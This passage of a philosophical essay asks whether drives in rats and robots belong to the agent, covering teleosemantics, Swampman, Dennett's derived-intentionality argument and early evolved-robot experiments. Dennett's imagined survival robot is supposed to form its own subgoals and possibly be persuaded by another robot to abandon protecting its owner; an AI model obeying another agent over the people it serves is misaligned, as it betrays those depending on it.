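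One can narrow the choice by asking what hunger does that other drives do not. Thirst and fear also help the rat survive and have young, but only hunger does so by getting food into it. This suggests that hunger is a desire for food, or for what food supplies. That reading also fits the fact that a sterilised rat still eats and is satisfied afterwards.

The engineered robot's drive begins a similar chain of effects. It sends the robot to the charger, the battery fills, the robot is ready when its owner wants it, and the floors get clean. The owner paid for all of this, but the robot's state is about charge rather than about being available to her. Availability is a later effect of charge, as descendants are a later effect of glucose. Sound wheels and an accurate map also make the robot available, while this drive's particular contribution is charge. If the robot charges to 60 overnight in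 a locked cupboard that its owner cannot open, its drive has achieved what it is a drive for, even though the robot is no use to her.

Suppose instead that the robot is designed to read the building's calendar, raising its set-point to 80 before a busy day and lowering it to 40 before a holiday, when a fuller battery would only age faster. The mechanism then varies the charge to keep the robot ready for the work ahead, so it would be reasonable to interpret the drive as being about readiness. The same would be true if artificial evolution had produced the rule that reads the calendar.

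A drive's function may also differ from what the drive tracks. Wright gave the example of freshwater plankton that keep the light around them roughly constant by moving up and down during the day. He thought the function of this behaviour was to keep their oxygen supply constant, but Okasha thinks it is more likely something else that goes with light, such as avoiding predators. In either case light is only a cue, as sweetness is for calories. On a teleosemantic account, the brain of an animal that works to get saccharin therefore misrepresents it as food. A robot whose charge sensor reads ten points too high likewise misrepresents its battery, because the sensor fails to perform its function.

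Whether either state is a representation is a separate question. Garson points out that the heart has a function but represents nothing. The robot's drive is the output of a subtraction and a squaring, and someone could reasonably say that it regulates charge without representing it. If so, the same might be true of the rat's hunger, and the rat's evolutionary history would not settle whether it is.

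### Swampman

If functions depend on history, then something with no history has no functions. Donald Davidson, an American philosopher, imagined such a thing in a 1987 paper. Lightning strikes a dead tree in a swamp while Davidson is standing nearby. The lightning destroys his body and, by coincidence, turns the tree into an exact physical replica of him. The replica, which he calls the Swampman, leaves the swamp, seems to recognise Davidson's friends and moves into his house. Davidson denied that it recognises his friends, because it has never met them, or that it means anything by the sounds it makes.

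Millikan considers an accidental double of this kind and accepts that no part of its body has a function. Its heart is not for circulating blood, its eyes are not for finding its way about, and scratching an itch has no function for it.

Now suppose the lightning makes a duplicate of the rat instead, at a moment when the rat is hungry. The duplicate's hunger has no function on Millikan's account, but lacking a function does not remove any of a drive's causes or effects. The hunger will still send the duplicate to the food, because the same nerves fire and the same muscles contract.

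The duplicate can be harmed too. Suppose the lightning copies the mutant rat, whose glucose set-point is too low. Both animals will weaken and may die. Millikan holds that the mutant's regulation is defective but the duplicate's is not, since a creature of accident "falls under no norms". The low set-point is still as bad for the duplicate as for the mutant, so what is bad for an animal does not depend on whether any of its parts is failing at its function.

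It is less clear whether hunger would feel bad to the duplicate. If the feeling depends on current brain activity, the duplicate's hunger feels just like the original's. Someone could argue that feelings also depend on history, but a theory of function does not establish that claim about consciousness.

Millikan replies that intuitions about the double are not evidence against her account. Many people who understood the word "gold" have mistaken fool's gold for gold. Similarly, the double's heart has every mark of a purpose without having one. In the actual world these marks are reliable, because nothing nearly so complicated has ever come into being without a history of the right kind. She compares them to the red of litmus paper, which is an excellent sign of acidity but not what acidity is.

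Neander replied in 1996 by comparing the Swampman to a Swampcow, a cow-shaped thing made by lightning. Biologists commonly classify animals by descent, so the Swampcow would not belong to the cattle species, however natural it might be to call it a cow. Few people think this refutes the biologists, and Neander argues that the Swampman is no better an objection to a historical account of what beliefs and desires are about.

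I think these replies defend the theory successfully, but they limit what it can tell us about ownership. If having a function is like being gold or being a cow, it is a matter of classification, and whether it makes any difference to the animal is a separate question. The duplicate rat suggests that it makes very little. Millikan's account also covers learned behaviour, so the duplicate would begin to acquire functions as soon as it learned anything. If it learned to press a lever for food, its lever-pressing would have a function while its hunger still had none, which is an odd basis for deciding which of the two is its own.

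A more realistic case leads to the same conclusion. Stray particles sometimes flip a single bit in a computer's memory. Suppose an engineer typed a set-point of 28, which in binary is 0011100, and a particle changed it to 0111100, which is 60. This robot behaves exactly like the engineered robot and the evolved robot. On Millikan's account its set-point is faulty, because the engineer's intention gave it the job of holding the battery at 28. But if the robot kept getting stranded at 28, the fault has helped it. Conversely, Cummins notes that the sex organs of certain salmon kill the fish by functioning as they should.

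### From what a drive is for to whose it is

A drive can perform its function and still harm the agent, or help the agent by failing to perform it, so knowing a drive's function does not show that the drive serves the agent. The historical theories identify the effect that explains why the drive is there, but not who benefits from that effect. Selection favoured the rat's hunger because it led to descendants, which usually required keeping the rat alive. A robot's set-point may serve its owner, but if a hobbyist built a robot simply because she wanted it to keep going, the function of its set-point would be to benefit the robot (if a robot can benefit from anything).

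Animals have derived functions too, so the term "derived" does not by itself show that the engineered robot's drive is borrowed and the rat's is not. Roloff, in *The Indispensability of Relational, Adapted, and Derived Proper Functions*, argues that every selected-effects theory needs derived functions to account for traits that first appear during an individual's life, and for states that represent things the individual's ancestors never met. If a woman wants to see a film that came out last week, natural selection did not favour that desire in her ancestors. Its function derives from the mechanisms by which she forms desires, and it is hers if any desire is.

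Her desire differs from the robot's 60 because a mechanism in her produced it, whereas a mechanism in the engineer produced the 60. This difference bears on whether a drive is the agent's own in the sense that the agent's activity produced it. But it does not make the rat's glucose set-point her own in that sense, because nothing she did gave it its function. If the rat comes to prefer one kind of pellet because it made her feel better after a fast, that preference is much more plausibly hers, since its function derives from a learning mechanism inside her. The engineered robot can learn too, and when it comes to favour a particular wall socket, that preference is more plausibly its own than the 60 is.

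## 1985 to 2006: Dennett's argument that we are artefacts too

Unlike Millikan, other philosophers of the 1980s used the word "derived" to mark something as inferior. They held that thoughts have *original intentionality*, while signs, books and computers have only *derived intentionality*. Intentionality means being about something, as a belief can be about Paris or hunger can be for food. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* gives the example of a red octagon, which means "stop" to drivers only because people have agreed that it should. A thought about stopping seems to need no such agreement.

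A regress argument also suggests that something must have meaning in its own right. If a sentence gets its meaning from speakers' mental states, and those states get theirs from further states that interpret them, the explanation never ends. *Teleosemantics* (2016) uses this regress to show why philosophers want an account of original intentionality.

John Searle, an American philosopher, applied the distinction to computers in 1980. *Intentionality* (Allen, 2001) summarises his view that saying a computer running a program believes something is at best a metaphor, which depends on the minds of the people who use the machine. On this view, the battery robot's drive is about charge only in the way that a fuel gauge is about petrol.

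In the autumn of 1985, Daniel Dennett, another American philosopher, discovered that more of his colleagues accepted this than he had supposed. In a discussion of how a mental state can be mistaken, he suggested starting with a simple case, a vending machine that accepts a worthless metal disc. Jerry Fodor, whom he had counted as an ally, replied that the case was irrelevant because artefacts have only derived intentionality. Dennett circulated a response in 1986 and published it the next year as "Evolution, Error, and Intentionality", which begins with the vending machine.

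### A coin detector goes to Panama

Dennett's machine is an American soft-drink dispenser with a device for telling quarters from other objects. When the device accepts a coin, it enters an internal state that he calls Q, and one would naturally say that Q means "this is a quarter". Some metal slugs also put it into Q. These cases are mistakes because the people who designed, bought and use the machine want it to detect quarters. Physics alone does not make them mistakes, since the device responds to slugs and quarters by the same laws.

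Now suppose someone ships the machine to Panama. Between 1966 and 1984, Panama issued quarter-balboa coins that a standard vending machine cannot distinguish from U.S. quarters, because American mints struck them from the same stock. Nothing inside the device has changed and it works just as it did at home, but different events now count as mistakes. The quarter-balboa, a slug in the United States, is the right coin in Panama, and the U.S. quarter is now the slug.

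Dennett agrees with Millikan that selection determines when Q stops meaning "quarter". If the holder of the local Pepsi-Cola franchise picked the machine for its ability to detect balboas, then it is right the first time it accepts one, even if its counter still shows more than a million coins from its use in America. If the machine arrived by accident, its first acceptance means nothing, though somebody may soon notice how useful it is and choose it for that purpose.

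The same thing could happen to a drive. Suppose a cleaning company sells the battery robot to a laboratory that tests chargers, and the laboratory wants it because it reliably draws current until its battery reaches 60 per cent. The function of the 60 per cent threshold would change from keeping a cleaner running to putting a load on chargers, even though nobody had altered the setting.

Few people mind this sort of thing in a machine, but Dennett's opponents object when he treats human beings in the same way. He imagines a man, Jones, who sees a horse and thinks "horse". Someone then takes Jones to a planet whose "schmorses" look just like horses but belong to a different kind. Believers in original intentionality say there must be a fact about whether Jones, on seeing a schmorse, is wrongly thinking "horse" or rightly thinking "schmorse", even if nobody can discover it. Dennett thinks there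 is no deeper fact about Jones than there is about the coin detector.

### A robot built to last until 2401

His second thought experiment is meant to make that conclusion easier to accept. Suppose you want to see the twenty-fifth century, and the only way to get there is to sleep in a refrigerated capsule until 2401. You can't count on your descendants to look after the capsule for four hundred years, so you need a system to protect it and supply it with energy. You might build a fixed installation in a place with plenty of sunlight and water, but it could not move if someone decided to build a motorway through the site. Or you could put the capsule inside a giant robot that finds new energy sources and avoids danger. Dennett points out that plants and animals correspond roughly to these two strategies.

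You will be unconscious, so the robot has to make its own plans. Other people may have had the same idea, so it may have to compete with their robots for energy and lubricants, and it would do better if it could weigh up the benefits of an alliance. It will need to monitor its own states and report on them. You gave it one ultimate goal, to preserve you, but it will work out subsidiary goals as circumstances change, some of which may occupy it for a century or turn out to be mistakes. Another robot might even persuade it to stop protecting you for some other cause, even if that meant its own destruction.

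Someone who believes that artefacts have only derived intentionality has to say that this robot only seems to plan and decide. Dennett answers that the biologist Richard Dawkins had already described organisms, including us, in the same way, as survival machines for their genes, which cannot act quickly or intelligently on their own behalf. If the robot's purposes are merely derived because an outside process built it to preserve something else, ours are derived for the same reason.

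One can either accept, with Dennett, that human purposes are derived, and add that they are no worse for it, or give up the principle that an outside origin makes purposes derived. If one gives up the principle, the robot may have original purposes too. Anyone who still wants to say that people have original purposes and robots don't has to find another difference in how the two came about.

Dennett's survival robot is far cleverer than a rat or a battery robot, which makes it harder to dismiss. But the principle he attacks concerns only where a system's purposes came from, so it applies to simple drives too. If the battery robot's set-point of 60 is merely derived because an engineer typed it in, then the rat's glucose set-point is merely derived because natural selection produced it.

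Dennett (1994), in *Postscript, 1994*, recalls his astonishment that philosophers ignored this argument or dismissed it as too radical, although the biology it rested on was uncontroversial. He is right about the biology, since nobody disputes that selection shaped bodies in ways that tended to spread the genes that build them. But a critic can accept this and still deny that it settles anything about meaning, so the argument depends on its philosophical steps.

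### A designer that represents nothing

One of those steps looks weak, because an engineer knows what she wants and genes don't know anything. Dennett admits that it seems embarrassing to explain real human purposes by genes' purposes, which are only a figure of speech.

Dennett answers that genes benefit from the design, but natural selection does the designing. Selection has no foresight and represents nothing, but it can favour a design for one reason rather than another, as it favoured hearts for their pumping and not for their noise. So a design can have a reason that nobody ever thought of. Dennett concludes that if anything has original intentionality, meaning intentionality not derived from anything else, it is natural selection. This also stops the regress, because the chain of explanation ends in a process that has no thoughts to interpret.

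*Defending Non-Derived Content* (2006) distinguishes four conclusions that Dennett seems to want: that humans lack original intentionality, that they have only the derived kind, that there is no distinction between the two, and that there is no such thing as original intentionality. It argues that he establishes none of them for the contents of thoughts. In a note that matters for drives, it argues that human development may produce some innate representations, but that these are not representations *for* the genes, because genes do not use them.

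This is a good objection to one of Dennett's comparisons. He writes that a shopping list in the head has no more intrinsic meaning than a shopping list on paper. But the paper list gets its meaning from a shopper who can already think about milk, and natural selection doesn't think, so it can't give the rat's hunger meaning in that way. When Dennett calls the rat's hunger derived, he can mean only that an earlier process explains how it came to be about food.

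The objection does not separate the rat from the robot, however. When the engineer typed 60, she was thinking that the robot should keep enough charge to work. But the robot's drive, like hunger and unlike the list, works without anyone reading it. A low battery would send the robot to its charger even if everyone who knew about the 60 had died.

Dennett also argues that when two interpretations of a function are equally good, neither is the true one, because no document records what natural selection "had in mind". The panda's "thumb", for example, is a wrist bone that does a thumb's work, and he thinks there is no further fact about which it really is. One can reject this conclusion and still accept the rest of his argument. He doesn't defer to human designers either. If someone tries to make a pocket watch and produces something useless as a watch but superb as a paperweight, her intention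 doesn't settle what it is for. He says we usually do better to look at what a thing is good at than at the history of its design. This weakens any attempt to decide who a drive belongs to by asking who first installed it.

Millikan (2021), in *Reading Mother Nature's Mind*, agrees with Dennett that human purposes come from natural selection but denies that this makes them indefinite. She argues that losing the evidence about a history does not make the history itself indeterminate. What selection favoured may be vague in places, but she expects most of nature's purposes to be definite within narrow limits. If she is right, the rat's hunger can be definitely for food even though an outside process made it so.

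Millikan also argues that history matters. Suppose the marks on the visible part of a sheet of paper resemble the streets around a friend's house in Stockholm. We could reasonably expect the hidden part to resemble the rest of Stockholm only if the paper had the right kind of history, for instance if someone had drawn it as a map. Similarly, Millikan thinks a creature's sensible behaviour so far gives us reason to expect more of it only because we assume that something designed the creature to behave sensibly. The designer may be natural selection or something that natural selection designed, such as an engineer. Her argument therefore gives us the same reason to expect sensible behaviour from a well-made robot as from a well-adapted rat.

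### Can an agent earn its purposes by learning?

Fred Dretske, an American philosopher whom Dennett was criticising, agreed that an artefact at first has only the purposes people give it. He distinguished functions that people assign from natural functions, which do not depend on anyone's interpretation. People can use a column of mercury in a glass tube, for example, to measure either temperature or atmospheric pressure, because it responds to both. Dretske thought that learning could give an animal's internal states functions that no one had assigned.

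The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains how this is supposed to work with the example of a teacher who trains an organism until one of its internal states responds to real dogs but not to foxes or stuffed dogs. The state has then acquired the function of indicating dogs, so if a fox later triggers it in bad light, the organism has made a mistake.

Dretske thought the survival robot could go through the same process. Its engineers could assign functions to its states, but however well they foresaw the conditions it would meet, only its own experience could give those states natural functions. He told Dennett that people might create an artefact that *acquired* original intentionality, but not one that had it at the moment of creation.

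For the battery robot, this would mean that the 60 has only an assigned function, while the robot's learned preference for one wall socket has a natural one. But Dretske applied the same rule to animals. He denied that there are innate beliefs or concepts, and thought that beliefs and desires explain only learned behaviour. His rule therefore gives the rat's inborn regulation of glucose no higher standing than the robot's 60, and the rat's acquired taste for one kind of pellet no higher standing than the robot's preference for one socket.

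Fodor objected that learning has no clear end point. Children use words rightly and wrongly for years, and there is no particular moment when their mistakes begin to count. Even a clear end point would not settle what the pupil's state means. Suppose the pupil sees a fox just after its training ends and goes into its "dog" state. It would have reacted to the same fox in the same way just before the end. The training is therefore as consistent with the state meaning "dog or fox" as with its meaning "dog", and if it means "dog or fox", the pupil has made no mistake. One can insist that the teacher meant dogs, but this makes the meaning depend on someone else's intentions, which Dretske was trying to avoid. Slater likewise argues in *Naturalizing Semantics* that Dretske's appeal to learning fails to explain how misrepresentation is possible.

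The part of the argument about the teacher is weaker when the robot learns without one. If the robot's favourite socket goes dead, its battery stops filling and the preference weakens, whatever anyone intended. Learning also doesn't have to stop on a particular day for a preference to have a function, because the function could become more definite as the robot has more successes and failures. But the robot counts a socket as a success because charging there brings its battery closer to 60. The rat likewise learns to like a pellet because the pellet relieves a hunger that it did not learn. In both cases, the learned purposes depend on a standard that existed before the learning started.

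Dennett also argues that if trial and error during a lifetime can give a state a natural function, then trial and error over the lifetime of a species should too, since this is how inborn mechanisms arise. It seems arbitrary to count only trial and error within one individual.

Dennett's example is a cuckoo chick. Soon after it hatches in another bird's nest, it looks for the other eggs and tries to roll them over the edge, which removes its rivals for the foster parents' attention. It has not learned to do this, and it surely has no idea why it does it. But the behaviour has a reason, and the chick is the one that benefits. Dennett asks how far this reason is the chick's own and how far it is "free-floating", meaning that natural selection has acted on it but nobody need have thought of it. He takes this to be a matter of degree, with the chick near one end and a cold-blooded human murderer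 who knows what he is doing near the other. Dretske wanted a sharp boundary, but Dennett does not believe that a history of learning could supply one.

The chick's drive is part of the chick and serves it, but the chick did not learn the drive and cannot reflect on it. If we call this drive the chick's own, we can't refuse to call the robot's drive its own merely because the robot did not learn it.

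### Nanay's two objections

Nanay (2006), in *Symmetry between the intentionality of minds and machines?*, denies that natural selection is to us what a programmer is to a computer. A computer's intentionality is derived because the programmer's design explains it. For ours to be derived in the same way, natural selection would have to explain it, and Nanay gives two reasons to doubt that it does.

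Philosophers dispute whether selection explains why any individual has its traits. Elliott Sober holds, as Cummins does, that selection only removes things. Nanay illustrates this with an animal that has two offspring, a female with a useful new trait and a male without it. The male dies young, and the female has a daughter who also has the trait. On Sober's view, the daughter has it because a mutation gave it to her mother and she inherited it, and her uncle's death made no difference to whether she has it.

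Karen Neander accepted this reasoning for a single round of selection. For instance, if the fastest-growing crystal in a pool crowds out the others, the competition hasn't changed that crystal's structure. But she argued that *cumulative* selection is different, because each round starts with the survivors of the last and small changes add up.

A simple example shows how much difference this makes to the evolved robot. Suppose a hundred simulated robots all start with a set-point of 20, and each copy's set-point is five points above or below its parent's, with equal chances. Reaching 60 in eight generations requires eight upward steps in a row. If the program copies every robot once per generation, whatever its set-point, each line of descent has a 1 in 2⁸, or 1 in 256, chance of reaching 60, so the experimenter should expect fewer than one such robot in her hundred. If instead the program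 deletes the robots that moved down in each generation and makes two copies of each one that moved up, about fifty of the hundred will have a set-point of 60 after eight generations.

Sober can still say that each of the fifty got its setting of 60 by mutation and inheritance, and that the deletions explain only how common that setting is. But Nanay concedes that Dennett needs only the claim about populations, since Dennett is talking about human intentionality in general. Nanay has also defended a version of Neander's conclusion for cases where resources are limited, so that the uncle's death might leave more food for his niece.

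If Sober were right, the rat would have her glucose set-point because of mutation and inheritance, not selection. But she caused neither her ancestors' mutations nor the famines that killed their rivals, so her set-point would still come from outside her, and the comparison with the robot would still hold.

Nanay's second objection is that "derived" has to mean more than "partly explained by something external". His shirt is white partly because he didn't drip coffee on it that morning, but its colour isn't derived from that. A programmer's design, however, is *sufficient* to explain what a computer is supposed to do. The same is true of a corkscrew, which is for opening bottles simply because someone designed it to do that. If a factory makes thousands of corkscrews, the design applies to the type, and each one has its function because it belongs to that type.

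Natural selection would have to work through types as well. It favoured my ancestors' hearts for pumping, and my heart is for pumping only if it is the same type of thing as theirs. Nanay considers how to decide whether two organs are of the same type. We can't define hearts as whatever has the function of pumping, since that function is what we are trying to explain. We can't go by shape either, because a fish's heart has one auricle and an amphibian's has two, and a malformed heart is still a heart. Descent looks more promising, but if two organs are of the same type when the genes behind them are copies of one another, then an eagle's wing is the same type of thing as the foreleg of an ancient amphibian.

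Counting only *recent* ancestors creates a puzzle about eyes, because the eagle's eyes do seem to be the same type of thing as the ancient amphibian's. The only relevant difference between eyes and forelimbs is that selection kept favouring eyes for seeing but began to favour forelimbs for something new. "Recent" therefore has to mean "since selection last changed what it favoured the trait for". Nanay concludes that this is circular, because it brings function back in.

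The circularity is less serious than Nanay suggests. Selection acted on the eagle's ancestors before this eagle hatched, so we can pick out the stretch of the lineage in which forelimbs spread because they were good for flying, and then say that a forelimb inherited from that stretch is for flying. This assumes a fact about the ancestors, but not that *this* wing has any function. However, it makes "this wing is for flying because selection favoured its type for flying" nearly true by definition, and Nanay could fairly complain that the statement explains little.

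But corkscrews have the same problem. A corkscrew with a blunt tip may never open a bottle, and we still class it as a corkscrew because its makers meant it to be one. Its type depends on its design, just as the wing's type depends on selection. The objection would also undermine Millikan's and Neander's theories, because if nobody can say which type a heart belongs to, the rat has no selected functions at all. That would not give her original purposes that the robot lacks. Nanay himself concludes only that Dennett's argument doesn't spare anyone comparing computers with minds from having to look at how computers work.

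### Genes, owners and whose interests a drive serves

In Dennett's comparison, genes take the place of the sleeper in the capsule. An organism's interests can conflict with those of its genes, just as the robot's can conflict with the sleeper's. Contraception is the standard example. Natural selection gave people a desire for sex because sex led to children, but a couple using contraception can satisfy the desire without having any. The psychologist Keith Stanovich devoted *The Robot's Rebellion* (2004) to the idea that people can notice when a goal serves their genes against their own interests and refuse to follow it. Dennett likewise says that although we would not exist without our genes' interests, we can learn to ignore them and decide for ourselves what is worth pursuing.

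An owner's interests can conflict with her robot's too, if robots have interests. Suppose a cleaning company leases its robots and has to return them in a month. It may raise every set-point to 100, because full batteries allow longer shifts and someone else will have to deal with the damaged cells. The new setting benefits the company but shortens the robots' working lives.

The two conflicts differ, though, because the people at the company want something and genes do not. If the robot stops cleaning, the company has dirty floors and someone is annoyed. If a couple uses contraception, no gene is disappointed, and Dennett himself puts the genes' "interests" in quotation marks. A critic could reasonably say that the robot's drive may serve another party literally, while the rat's hunger does so only metaphorically.

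The company can also change the cleaning robot's set-point from 60 to 100 tonight. Natural selection can change set-points only in later generations, not in a living rat. The survival robot is more like the rat in this respect, because the sleeper has given up all control over it until 2401.

These differences are real, but they depend on the robot's present situation. Suppose the company goes bankrupt and one forgotten robot keeps charging itself in an abandoned building that still has power. It no longer has a master, though an engineer still chose its set-point. Conversely, a laboratory could fit a rat with a pump that controls its glucose to suit an experiment. The rat would then have something like a master, though its hunger still came from natural selection. Whether a drive serves somebody else is therefore a separate question from where it came from.

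### From meanings to needs

Dennett's argument is about meaning, and it may not tell us anything about needs. What counts as a mistake for the coin detector depends on what people want from it, so this can change when the detector is moved. A rat sent to Panama would still need glucose, whatever use a new owner found for it. Whether the rat will starve is a matter of fact, even if there is no deeper fact about what Q means.

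The battery robot is an intermediate case. It needs charge to run, whoever owns it and wherever it is. But if its new owner uses it to prop a door open, it does this just as well with a flat battery, so it is no longer clear that going flat is a way of failing. A rat used the same way would still need to eat, whereas the robot's need for charge depends partly on what counts as its working, and its owner has some say in that.

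So Dennett's claim that there is no fact beyond the best interpretation does not apply to the rat's need for food. This gives his critics a better way to distinguish the rat from the robot than original intentionality did, but the distinction does not depend on how either came to exist. A duplicate of the rat created by lightning would also starve without food, and a robot that fell to pieces without power would need charge whoever had designed it, even if it were used only as a doorstop.

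Dennett's reasoning against the principle that an outside origin makes a purpose merely derived does carry over to drives, because it relies only on the fact that design and evolution are both external processes. At most, it shows that origin in an outside process cannot, by itself, distinguish the robot's drives from the animal's.

That conclusion leaves open whether the kind of outside process matters. Someone could accept Dennett's account of purposes without a designer's intention and still hold that a designer who intends a drive has a claim on it that natural selection never has.

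## 1991 to 2001: the first simulated creatures and robots whose drives evolved

Dennett's survival robot was imaginary, but in the 1990s researchers began to build agents, some simulated and some physical, whose drives evolved through variation and selection. Three experiments from 1991 to 2001 let us check how much of such a drive came from a designer.

### Creatures that inherit their judgements

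In most machine learning, a person decides what counts as doing well. Ackley and Littman (1992, often dated 1991) asked in *Interactions Between Learning and Evolution* whether a creature could learn when natural selection was the only feedback. Their simulated creatures live on a grid with plants to eat, trees to hide in, walls to bump into and carnivores that hunt them.

The original paper gives few of its settings, so the fullest description comes from a reconstruction by Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo (2026), *Survival Dynamics of Neural and Programmatic Policies in Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning*. They built the world as a grid of 100 by 100 squares and chose their own numbers where they had to. Each creature has up to 100 units of energy and one unit of health. A move uses 0.3 units of energy, and eating a plant restores up to 100. Bumping into a wall or being attacked by a carnivore removes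 a tenth of full health. A creature dies when its energy or health reaches zero. If its energy reaches 60, it can use 50 to reproduce. There is no fitness function, because creatures that gather enough energy have offspring and the rest do not.

Each creature inherits two small neural networks, whose numerical weights set how strongly each input affects each output. Both networks receive the same inputs: what is nearby in each direction, and the creature's own energy and health. The *action network* uses them to choose a move, and the *evaluation network* uses them to produce a single number that rates how good the situation is. Learning changes the action network's weights during the creature's life, but the evaluation network's weights stay as inherited.

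After each move, the creature compares its new judgement with the last one. If the judgement has risen, say from 0.5 to 0.6, the creature adjusts its action network to make the same move more likely in similar circumstances. If it has fallen, the creature makes the move less likely. This resembles Keramati and Gutkin's rule that reward is the fall in drive, except that here a rise in judgement takes the place of a fall in drive. The program contains no rule that plants are good. A creature whose evaluation network gives nearby plants a positive weight will learn to approach them, and one with a negative weight will learn to avoid them and will probably starve.

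These judgements are cruder than hunger. Each evaluation network has a single layer, which adds up its weighted inputs and squashes the total into a fixed range. If a nearby plant raises the judgement when the creature is starving, it also raises it when the creature is full. A rise in energy can be rewarding too, but a network that rates more energy as better cannot rate a middling level above a high one, so the creature's set-point is in effect at the top of the scale.

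Ackley and Littman compared creatures that both evolved and learned with creatures that did only one of these, creatures with fixed random weights, and creatures that wandered at random. Populations that both evolved and learned survived to the end of the simulation more often than populations that did only one. Their paper includes no statistical tests, so Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo ran 4,000 trials with each kind of creature. They stopped a trial when every creature had died, or after 2,000 steps.

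| Kind of creature | Average steps before the population died out or the trial ended | Trials that reached 2,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Evolution and learning | 1,075 | 479 |
| Learning alone | 1,015 | 347 |
| Fixed random weights | 905 | 133 |
| Random wandering | 864 | 132 |
| Evolution alone | 837 | 92 |

The combination of evolution and learning again did best, though it beat learning alone by only about 60 steps. Evolution alone did worse than wandering at random, perhaps because 2,000 steps was too short for selection to have much effect.

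It is harder to explain why learning alone did well, because those creatures learned from judgements that selection had not shaped. Perhaps a creature that keeps changing its behaviour is less likely to walk into the same wall until it dies. If so, part of the benefit of learning in this world did not depend on good judgements, and the comparison is weaker evidence for the value of evolved drives than it first appears.

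Ackley and Littman also ran one well-adapted population far beyond the original time limit. It survived for a long time before dying out. They attributed its longevity to the Baldwin effect and its extinction to what they called *shielding*.

The Baldwin effect is named after the psychologist James Mark Baldwin, who proposed in 1896 that learning could affect the course of evolution. *How to Shift Bias* describes two parts of the effect. First, learning speeds up evolution because it lets creatures with partly suitable genes survive and reproduce. But learning also has disadvantages, so an inborn version of the same behaviour can be better, and over many generations selection may replace the learned behaviour with an instinct.

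A good inborn behaviour can therefore shield a bad inherited judgement from selection. Imagine a lineage that likes plants and has to learn to approach them. After many generations its members approach plants from birth, so liking plants no longer makes much difference to whether they eat. A mutation that reverses the liking would now do little immediate harm, because the mutant would still begin life by walking towards plants and might breed before its judgements had taught it to stop. Bad judgements can then accumulate until learning, which still follows them, does the creatures more harm than good.

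This sequence fits well with Godfrey-Smith's account of function, on which a trait keeps its function only while selection maintains it. The liking for plants acquires a function when it helps creatures learn to eat, and loses that function once the behaviour is inborn. The liking is still part of the creature and still directs what the creature learns, but it may no longer serve the creature or its genes. So a drive that evolved in a lineage can come to work against it.

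### A robot that went back to its charger

Most of this early work used simulations, but in *Evolution of Homing Navigation in a Real Mobile Robot* (1996), Floreano and Mondada reported a run of artificial evolution on a physical robot. They used a Khepera, which is round, two-wheeled and 55 millimetres across. It moved in a walled arena of 40 by 45 centimetres in a dark room. A tower of small lamps stood over one corner, where they had painted the floor black to represent a charger.

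The robot had a simulated battery that ran from full to empty in 50 steps, or about 20 seconds. Passing over the black paint refilled it instantly. A trial ended when the battery ran out or after 150 steps. Floreano and Mondada simulated the battery to save time. The real one lasted 40 minutes and took another 30 to charge, and they estimated that evolving with it would have taken about six years instead of ten days.

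At each step the robot earned a score:

score = V × (1 − i)

Here *V* is the average speed of the two wheels and *i* is the activity of the most active proximity sensor, both on a scale from 0 to 1. A robot therefore scored well by moving fast and staying away from walls. Steps on the black paint earned nothing. A robot's final score was the sum of its step scores divided by 150.

Recharging does not appear in this formula, and a robot could do reasonably well by spinning in the middle of the arena. But a robot that never recharged had only 50 steps to score in, so its total could not exceed 50/150, or about 0.33. Two well-timed visits to the charger gave it up to 150 steps. Floreano and Mondada put the highest practical score at about 0.7.

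The controller was a network with twelve inputs from eight proximity sensors, two light sensors, a floor-colour sensor and a battery-level sensor. These fed five intermediate units, which fed the two wheels. The intermediate units also received their own previous activity, so the robot could respond differently to the same scene depending on what had just happened. Each genome had 102 numbers. The researchers tested 100 genomes one at a time on the robot, gave the better ones more offspring, mixed and mutated the offspring, and repeated this for 240 generations. The networks did not learn during their trials.

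The best robot of the last generation crossed the arena at nearly full speed and returned to the charger when its battery was about a tenth full, with roughly five steps to spare. It stayed only long enough to turn round. The run also worked with different starting weights, and took only 150 generations. But with small obstacles in the arena from the beginning, the robots never learned to reach the charger regularly. Adding the obstacles later, once the robots could already find the charger, was only partly successful after almost 1,000 hours. The evolved behaviour therefore depended heavily on one arena, whereas a hungry rat can look for food in a house it has never seen.

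### Drive, need or habit?

A robot could return to its charger on time without using its battery reading. If it always drove the same 45-step loop, it would arrive with five steps of charge left.

Floreano and Mondada ran a test that counts against this. They started the robot from four places equally far from the charger, sometimes with a full battery and sometimes with only six steps of charge left. It avoided the charger when the battery was full and drove straight there when it was low. When they turned off the lamps, the robot drove much as before until its last 18 steps, then began to circle in the middle of the arena, probably looking for the light. So the battery reading changed the robot's behaviour when it fell to about a third.

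It is less clear whether the robot needed the charge in the strict sense. The battery was a number in a program, and when it reached zero the program ended the trial and went on to the next network. The physical robot drew its electricity through a cable and would have run just as well without the simulated charge. Each network needed charge only to go on controlling the robot, and only because the experimenters had written that rule. They were building a real charger, which would have made the need physical.

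The evidence for a drive is that one of the network's five intermediate units, labelled v_h4, behaved as a drive should. Its activity was low and steady most of the time, apart from a brief change after each turn. When the battery reached the critical level, the activity began to rise and kept rising until the robot reached the charger.

However, nothing in the network corresponds to the battery robot's stored value of 60. The evolved robot let its charge fall from full to a tenth before it recharged, so it was keeping its charge above a minimum, like Ashby's lower limit for blood glucose, rather than holding it at a particular level. Nobody had written this minimum down or could have changed it by editing one number.

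The activity of the unit v_h4 also varied with the robot's position and the direction it faced. Floreano and Mondada found this by taking single readings with the robot standing at regularly spaced points and the feedback between the units held constant. The readings formed a kind of map of the arena, which was very similar for a full battery and a low one. The unit responded to the battery only while the robot was moving freely. Floreano and Mondada cautiously compare the map with the "place cells" in a rat's hippocampus, which fire when the rat is in a particular location. In 2010, Floreano and Keller repeated the comparison in *Evolution of Adaptive Behaviour in Robots by Means of Darwinian Selection*, writing that the robot combines information about its location with its battery level to time its return.

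It would be a mistake to call v_h4 the robot's hunger. The researchers recorded this unit but never switched it off alone, so they showed that its activity correlates with the return to the charger, not that it causes the return. Cutting all the feedback connections left the robot unable to navigate properly, so that test did not isolate the part that handles charge. Harvey, who works on evolved robots himself, gives a more general reason in *Evolution and the Origins of the Rational*. He thinks mental terms can describe a whole agent but should never label its parts. Someone can list all the cogs and springs in a clock without mentioning time. On this view, the robot may have a drive to recharge even if none of its components is that drive.

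The robot as a whole seems best described as having an internal condition that depends on its charge and sends it to the charger, more strongly as the charge runs low. This counts as a drive if a minimum charge level can serve in place of a set-point.

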